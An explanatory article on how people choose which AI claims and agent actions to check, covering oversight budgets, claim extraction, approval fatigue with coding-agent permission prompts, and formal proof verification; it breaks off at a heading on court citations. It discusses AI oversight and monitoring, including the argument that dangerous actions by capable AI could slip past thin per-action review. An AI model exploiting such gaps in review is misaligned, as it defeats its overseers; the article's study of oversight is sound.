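# Choosing which AI claims to check: every output, or only the load-bearing and suspect ones

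## What is there to decide when an AI produces more than people can check?

People who rely on an AI system usually cannot check everything it produces. A language model (a program that generates text or code from written instructions) can write a long report in minutes, but checking it may take a person days. Selective checking means examining part of the output closely and accepting the rest on weaker grounds, or on none, so the person checking has to decide which part to examine.

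The gap is wider with AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users facing a stream of intermediate actions too fast to review meaningfully. InfoQ, a software news site, reported in 2026 that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a week. Reading each one for half an hour would take 650 hours, the full working week of about 16 people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) quotes Stripe's figure but cautions that it does not measure how deeply anyone reviews the changes.

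### A report of 40 claims

We will use an invented example throughout. A hospital asks an AI system whether it should change its drug supplier. The system returns a report of 40 claims, concluding that the hospital should switch. That conclusion depends on ten of the claims, such as those about the new supplier's prices, licence and delivery record. The other 30 are background, such as the year the supplier was founded. Two of the 40 claims are false, and either could be among the ten or the 30. The reviewer who has to approve the change doesn't know how many claims are false or which ones. The reviewer has time to check only five carefully, and there are 658,008 ways to choose those five.

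A claim here is any statement that can be right or wrong, including a sentence in a report, a step in an argument, or an unwritten premise. For example, an agent's proposal to place the first order with a new supplier rests on the claims that the order is safe and that someone has authorised it. A claim is load-bearing if its being false would change the decision or materially change what the decision costs. It is suspect if there is some available sign that it is more likely than usual to be wrong.

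The oversight budget is the time, money or computing that someone can spend on checking over a given period. Here it covers five strong checks. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong checks from weak ones. A strong check, such as an expert's inspection or a test in the world, uses a lot of resources, and the paper treats its result as final. For the hospital, it might mean phoning the regulator to confirm a licence. A weak check uses few resources but is fallible, and it returns a score, such as the model's own confidence in a claim. The reviewer can accept or reject the claim on the score alone, or use a strong check.

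Treating strong checks as final is a simplification, because people checking the same claim can disagree. *DealsFlow* (2026), a test of an AI system that screens companies for venture capital investors, had two people independently rate 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports. They disagreed on 17 of the claims before comparing notes.

A check can miss a wrong claim or harmful action, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging or rejecting a correct claim or harmless action. The miss rate depends heavily on what the misses are divided by. Kiyani and colleagues divide them by the number of wrong items. If the hospital's reviewer catches one of the two false claims and accepts everything else, the miss rate by their measure is 50%, but only one of the 39 accepted claims is wrong, which is under 3%.

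The same thing happens with real medical text. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one OpenAI model answer 160 cardiology questions and a smaller one check the claims in its answers against the European guidelines. From a clinician's blind review of 100 accepted claims, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). However, a single run of the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the genuine errors. A manual audit of 606 flags attributed 284 to genuine errors, 235 to mistakes by the checker, and 87 to differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

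The base rate is the share of claims that are wrong before anyone checks: 2 in 40 for the hospital, or 5%. A low rate per claim can still mean a high rate per document. In *DealsFlow*, the raters found 84.2% of the claims fully supported, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) measures both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. On prompts that OpenAI picked for their difficulty, the GPT-5.6 Sol model had roughly 60% lower factual error rates than an earlier model. A cut of that size would take the hospital's base rate from 5% to 2%. If errors were independent, the chance that a 40-claim report contains at least one would fall from 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) to 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If errors cluster, fewer reports would contain one than these figures suggest.

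The *DealsFlow* raters also found nine material issues that the reports had left out. A reviewer going through a list of claims will not find such omissions unless they add "nothing important is missing" as a claim to check.

### Splitting a text into claims

Reports arrive as paragraphs, so someone or something has to cut them into claims before anyone can choose among them. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a system for this called Claimify. It works in four stages:

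1. It cuts the text into sentences and attaches neighbouring sentences to each as context.
2. A language model discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims opinion from the mixed ones.
3. The model looks for ambiguity, and sets a sentence aside if the context does not settle what it means.
4. The model breaks what remains into claims that a checker can understand on their own.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a splitter by three standards. Each claim must follow from the text. Together, the claims must cover the text's verifiable content. Each claim must also keep enough context that adding more would not reverse the checker's verdict.

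The last standard is the hardest to meet. Microsoft's article *Claimify* gives the example of a sentence about the World Trade Organization's history of supporting trade barriers against members that break their obligations. Without that condition, the claim becomes that the WTO has supported trade barriers. A checker would probably mark that false, since there is so much evidence of the WTO working to reduce them, and so raise a false alarm about a true sentence. A bad split can also hide an error. The hospital's report might state that the supplier has a licence for antibiotics from its second factory, when the licence covers only the first. If the splitter shortens this to "the supplier has a licence", the reviewer will confirm it and miss the error.

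Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often this happens by having a language model check each claim twice, once as extracted and once with its missing context restored. With Google searches as evidence, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. Only the shorter version passed for 6.5% of claims, which is the dangerous case, and only the fuller version passed for 5.0%. The verdicts differed for 11.9% to 13.0% of claims from three rival splitters. Some of these differences may be noise, since the two versions could bring up different web pages. Taken at face value, Claimify's rate would affect four or five of the hospital's 40 claims, about as many as the reviewer can check.

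Newer splitters rarely make things up. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims. One misstated its source, and 13 made no sense out of context. A similar check of veterinary answers in *VetScore* (2026) found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 passages, with no inventions or omissions. Lost context is the remaining weakness, and it may be hard to fix. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating single facts and preserving the meaning of the whole claim.

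The number 40 also depends partly on which tool splits the text into claims. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, a splitter called DnD contributed 27,717 claims and another, VeriScore, contributed 7,420 from the same collection of chatbot answers. Any percentage of claims, including the base rate, therefore depends partly on the splitter. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the choice of splitter can make a text look more accurate than it is. Splitters also set some sentences aside, which leaves no claims from them to check. Claimify labeled up to 5.4% of sentences "Cannot be disambiguated," depending on the underlying model, and a hospital that acts on the report still relies on those sentences.

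### A problem of quantity

An AI system may take so many actions that people don't have time to judge them all, even though they could judge any one of them if they spent long enough on it. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that this situation is more central to AI oversight than the one people often discuss, in which a system is so capable that no one could tell whether its actions were good, however long they looked. The hospital's reviewer is in the first situation, because an expert could understand any of the 40 claims but there is only time to check five.

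On this view, what matters is the per-action budget, the amount of checking each action can get. If the reviewer spreads the five strong checks evenly, each claim gets one eighth of a check. An error that takes a full check to expose will survive that, even though the same reviewer would have caught it easily by concentrating on it. Shlegeris expects this to matter for the first very powerful AI systems, which may not be much smarter than people. If a whole AI project spent its entire budget examining one of their dangerous actions, the action seems unlikely to stay hidden, but it seems quite likely to slip past the ordinary per-action budget. Shlegeris grants that some actions could be too subtle for even the entire budget to expose, and for those it makes no difference whether one calls the problem quantity or difficulty.

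Checking a single action can require understanding the plan it belongs to. A code reviewer, for example, has to know what a change was for and may want to read the tests and the record of the agent's work. This adds work to each check but doesn't change the argument, because the reviewer only needs to judge how good the proposed answer is, which is usually less work than finding the best one.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested one version of this trade-off. They trained language models to classify text, using a fixed budget to buy accurate labels, unreliable ones at a tenth of the price, or a mixture. When the budget could buy at most 64 accurate labels, buying only cheap ones was best. At 1,024 or more, buying only accurate ones was best, and at 256 and 512 a mixture was best. Labelling training data is different from checking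 a finished report, so the numbers do not carry over to the hospital. But the results show that the best mix of cheap and expensive judgements can change with the size of the budget alone.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the constraint in a formula. If V is the number of items that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available, then proper review of everything requires

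V × L ≤ C.

The hospital has V × L = 40 and C = 5, both measured in strong checks. When the inequality fails, some items go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review. Naito cites evidence of thinner review from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Hiring helps for a while. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity offsets 2.6 years of growth. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but some institutions already limit V directly. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The hospital could also reduce V by asking for a shorter report.

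Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways a checking process can fall short. It can have too little throughput, meaning reviewers can't check enough items at the required quality, or too much delay, meaning they reach a sound verdict too late to use it. The hospital could have either problem without the other. Its throughput is too low if it makes five quick phone calls and leaves 35 claims unchecked. Delay is the problem if a laboratory test of the new supplier's drugs might take a fortnight and the supplier's offer expires on Friday. Delay also leaves agents idle while they wait for approval, and makes training less effective when a model learns from verdicts as it goes.

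Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend a maximum load per reviewer. Once work exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing the system or pausing agents maintains the quality of review but makes everyone wait.

### Five ways to spend the budget

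The hospital's reviewer has five policies to choose from, and could combine some of them.

- Check everything. The reviewer finds the time for 40 strong checks, or stretches the time for five across all 40 claims.
- Check load-bearing claims. The reviewer works out which ten claims the recommendation rests on and spends the five checks among those.
- Check suspect claims. The reviewer ranks the 40 claims by how likely each is to be wrong, going by weak checks or other warning signs, and starts with the worst.
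- Check at random. The reviewer draws five claims by lot. A strong check on a claim picked this way is a spot check.
- Monitor everything and escalate some. A continuous monitor, meaning an automated weak check that runs on every output or action, looks at all 40 claims, and the reviewer spends strong checks on those it flags. Escalation is this passing of an item from a cheap check to a costlier one.

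## How well do people do when they are asked to check everything?

Until recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's popular coding agent, asked users to check everything by default. Before it ran a command or changed a file, it showed a permission prompt, which the user approved or refused. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving most of its plans to a different default called auto mode, in which a classifier (a weak automated check on each action) allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look dangerous.

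### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared the classifier with people before making the change. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

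The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier let through, and the remaining 110 got past both. On these figures, having the testers review whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline in people is usually called approval fatigue, because after enough requests they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

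Some of the drop may have occurred because testers who got through 50 prompts were fast clickers from the start. Data from a browser game make it less likely that this explains the whole drop. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters grouped the sessions by how many commands the player completed, so players were compared with others of similar speed. Every group improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, though players may have been rushing as time ran out rather than tiring.

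Fatigue can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result favours the setting the company was introducing. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving something destructive. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Noticing a dangerous command is also a different task from noticing a false statement in a report.

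Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have been working on different things.

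The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found the basic result easy to believe. He agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

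Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, although it has just reported an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice may be sound, because someone reviewing one change to a live database, knowing that it could go badly, is in a different position from someone facing the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. But the experiment did not test that kind of single review, so it does not directly support the advice.

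### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), reported 93% in March. A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 97 in 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

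As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the risk. It links user review to 105 of the 290 reports it analyses, and in 80 of them, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

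The software practitioners interviewed and those surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) both described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. These reasons differ from growing, well-earned trust in the tool, which is another possible explanation for the findings above.

Careful people don't seem to do much better either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't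 (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long developers had used agents. All of these figures are based on self-reports.

### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The difference is weak evidence that people pay better attention when they have fewer, more important decisions to make, because a plan also contains more to object to. If people do pay better attention in that situation, the hospital's reviewer should do better with five important claims than with all 40.

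Suppose users would object to 3% of individual steps, and a plan has 16 steps. If they judge each step exactly as they would judge a single command, they will object to something in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). So users could object to plans more often than to single commands without reading the plans more carefully.

Plans also show the problems developers most often care about. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in while an agent is working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A wrong approach is much easier to see in a plan than in one line of shell code. Users can also reject a sound plan because they would prefer another.

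How well people check also depends on how much information is on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the typical permission prompt is a raw command on a single line. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

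Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of information while keeping the number of decisions fixed. They asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

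Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43.3% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% with the best display, which combined the same facts as the log into one statement of what the action would do. This last improvement might be noise, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the gain came from giving people more information. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the best display.

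There is also some evidence that people don't give important decisions their full attention even when there are only a few. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI agent, making four analytical decisions and then recommending a policy. For each decision and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, more than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

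Both options were defensible, so the analysts made no error by agreeing. Still, these were experts making a handful of decisions that determined the whole result, and a coin flip largely settled what they chose. Cutting the number of decisions probably does help with fatigue, given the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. To judge whether users review plans well, we would need to know how many of the plans they approve are faulty, and the 39% figure doesn't measure that.

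### Why rare errors get through

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which visual search researchers call the prevalence effect. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh gives the example of airport security screeners, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there.

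This is partly reasonable. Suppose that half of all dangerous commands contain an unfamiliar web address, and so do 5% of harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with such an address has a 91% chance of being dangerous, and a sensible reviewer will stop it. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance falls to 1%, and a reviewer who approves the command will be right 99 times in 100. When dangerous commands are rare, people also have less reason to keep looking after a quick glance turns up nothing.

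The prevalence effect comes from the rarity of bad items, while fatigue comes from the number of items checked. Even a well-rested reviewer may therefore assume that the first claim of the day is fine.

The studies of agent approval fit this pattern, at least roughly:

| Study | Dangerous share of requests | What participants knew | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 50% | They were reviewing an agent's actions | 76% |
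| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | They were reviewing an agent's actions | 45% |
| Wauters | about 34% | They were playing a game about threats | about 66% |
| Anthropic | one prompt per session | They were being evaluated, but not on what | 13.6% |

Anthropic's testers faced the rarest threats and did far worse than anyone else. But they were also the only ones who hadn't expected to judge an agent's requests, and the threats differed between studies, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to rarity. Wauters warns that threats are much rarer in daily work than in the game, so the game's figure probably overstates how well developers catch threats at work.

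About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked one routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. The threat they missed most often was a familiar-looking command to run a project's "analyze" script, which 65% approved even though the history just above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside address.

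Because of the prevalence effect, as models improve and their errors become rarer, a person checking the output is likely to miss a larger share of the errors that remain. The total number missed can still fall. Suppose the error rate drops from 5% to 2% and, as a result, the reader's miss rate rises from 30% to 50%. In 1,000 claims, the reader would miss 10 errors instead of 15, but would also catch only 10 instead of 35.

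### Judging answers instead of commands

In other experiments, which are closer to the hospital's problem, people had to decide whether an AI's answer was correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

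In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

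The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The three summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants took nearly nine minutes per answer with the checklist, compared with six and a half with each of the others.

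For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the existing display. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

- Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, or 35 and 37 correct verdicts out of 48.
- Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old.
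- When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old.

Based on the averages in the paper, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct verdicts came from fewer false alarms. So the new display seems to have helped people find errors faster but not find more of them, and it left them surer of the wrong answers they accepted. The study had 12 participants, so any of these differences could shrink or grow in a larger one. But it is fairly clear that people missed nearly half the errors, even though half the answers were wrong and they had several minutes for each one.

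More time might not have helped them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to look into, which the model had written to help them evaluate its answer.

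GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and they did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants wrote that they trusted the model because they had found nothing to contradict it. But failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that none exists when you don't know the subject.

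The participants were mostly not experts, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker when the questions are easier for the judge. GPT-4 is also an old model. But the experiment suggests that a long search can still be a weak check. If the hospital's reviewer spends 20 minutes searching the web for signs that the new supplier is licensed, the search may turn up the supplier's own claims and leave the reviewer more confident in a false statement. A call to the regulator could take less time and would settle whether the supplier is licensed.

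### The cost in time

Researchers use the term "verification burden" for the time and effort people spend deciding whether AI output is good enough to use. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. They also cite a study in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The 19% figure covers the whole task, so it does not show how much of the delay came from checking.

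In a study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with their best display. At that rate, reviewing 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Participants also rated the work with the best display as much more demanding, at 43 against 27 on a standard workload questionnaire, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

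Reading all the output becomes a large job when several agents run at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains that this estimate is based on the average amount of text per session, not on time people actually spend reading. It also excludes the time needed to check claims, since someone who reads that a supplier has a licence still has to find out whether it does.

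Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Some of this is the delay that Shlegeris distinguishes from a lack of throughput, but the two are connected here because people supervising too many agents are slow to respond to each one.

Developers can save effort by using agents and still be unable to check all the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents generate. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, as very or extremely demanding.

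## When can every claim be checked cheaply?

People who check by reading get tired, and they miss rare errors even when they are fresh. A program doesn't get tired or miss errors because they are rare, and for some kinds of claim it can check every step reliably using few resources, so nobody has to choose which steps to examine. The clearest examples come from mathematics.

### How a proof checker works

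A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. Many recent ones are written in Lean. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small trusted program in Lean, the kernel, has to check every proof before anyone treats it as correct.

Suppose an author argues in a proof that a number is even because it is divisible by 4 and every number divisible by 4 is even. The kernel checks that the proof establishes both facts and that together they give exactly the stated conclusion. If any step fails, it rejects the proof. Fluent writing doesn't help a wrong argument pass, and it makes no difference whether a mathematician or an AI wrote it. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a step, or assume something extra as an axiom, but a program can find both.

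Checking a hard proof by hand is slow. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that when Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, and Lean's kernel checked all of it.

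The checking itself takes little time. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. But Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem, at 13 million lines, is more than five times the size of Mathlib and needs a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that his own machine ran out of memory when he tried to run the proof, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

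Writing a formal proof takes far more work than checking it, because Lean requires even the steps that a human author would skip. Claude generated about six billion tokens (fragments of words) over 11 days to write this one, which mathematicians had expected to take years. AI systems can now do the writing, so the method has become practical for many more results.

The kernel is itself software, so it can have bugs. One bug let a false proof through in July 2026, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to de Moura in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean now ships with four extra kernels, so users can recheck a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. One of the four comes with a formal proof of its own consistency.

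### A flaw that lasted 40 years

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of a much longer theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

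Translating the articles exposed errors, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But in 34 places Axiom had to depart from the published argument in a way it considered noteworthy, and the most serious case concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depends on a false assertion, to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom found another proof.

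So the classification survived, and someone who only wanted to know whether it was true could have trusted the experts. But a new proof that relied on the false assertion would have been flawed too. The flaw had lasted 40 years in a key part of one of the most famous proofs in mathematics, which suggests that many less famous proofs contain similar flaws.

### The statement still needs a reader

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement says what its author meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

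for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. If the author had also required a, b and c to be odd, the statement would be trivially true, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. The kernel would accept a proof a few lines long, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's theorem.

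This check is simple for Fermat's theorem, because Mathlib already contains a statement of the theorem and a program confirmed that Claude's statement matches it. The check is harder for the classification, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no larger family. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked those groups' definitions carefully, and he considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the best evidence that the statement is correct.

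That evidence helps rule out some mistakes. If a definition got one of the sporadic groups wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and impossible to prove. But if a mistake made the list too long, every finite simple group would still be on it, so a proof of the statement wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Even so, the machine greatly reduces how much a person has to read. If an expert could read 200 lines an hour, which is probably optimistic for definitions this dense, 5,600 lines would take 28 hours. The full 43.1 million lines would take more than 100 years of full-time work.

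Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three that had no Lean code. Lean would have caught that error. But Buzzard writes on Xena that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, so the kernel has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees that a paper has Lean code could easily assume it does.

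A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is true either way. But the kernel has checked only the Lean proof, so a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written one still has to check it.

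### What a proof about software guarantees

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any makes it fail. If none does, the programmer knows only that those inputs were harmless. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude turn fuzz tests into formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, checked the proofs.

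EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, which are places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Each proof guarantees that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

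The guarantee does not extend to:

- inputs of 64 MB or more
- parts of the library that the program doesn't reach from those entry points
- conditions outside the model, which assumes a program running in a single thread under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory, on a type of chip called RISC-V (most phones and servers use other types)
- wrong results that don't make the program fail.

Programmers call many errors of the last kind logic bugs, meaning that the software runs but breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If the hospital's ordering software read "10 boxes" as "100 boxes", it could still exit normally every time and satisfy a proof that it never crashes.

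A proof can also rule out wrong results if someone has written down what the right results are. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude also proved that compression code in Linux follows the published standard for its format. While working on the no-crash proofs, Claude found and drafted fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It could not complete a proof for some targets.

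For more complicated software, the description of correct behaviour is long enough to need serious checking itself. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines state what "secure" means for Signal and how the chip behaves. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours. A small team could manage that, although the experiments on people reviewing AI output give little reason to expect it would catch every mistake.

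### Citations in court

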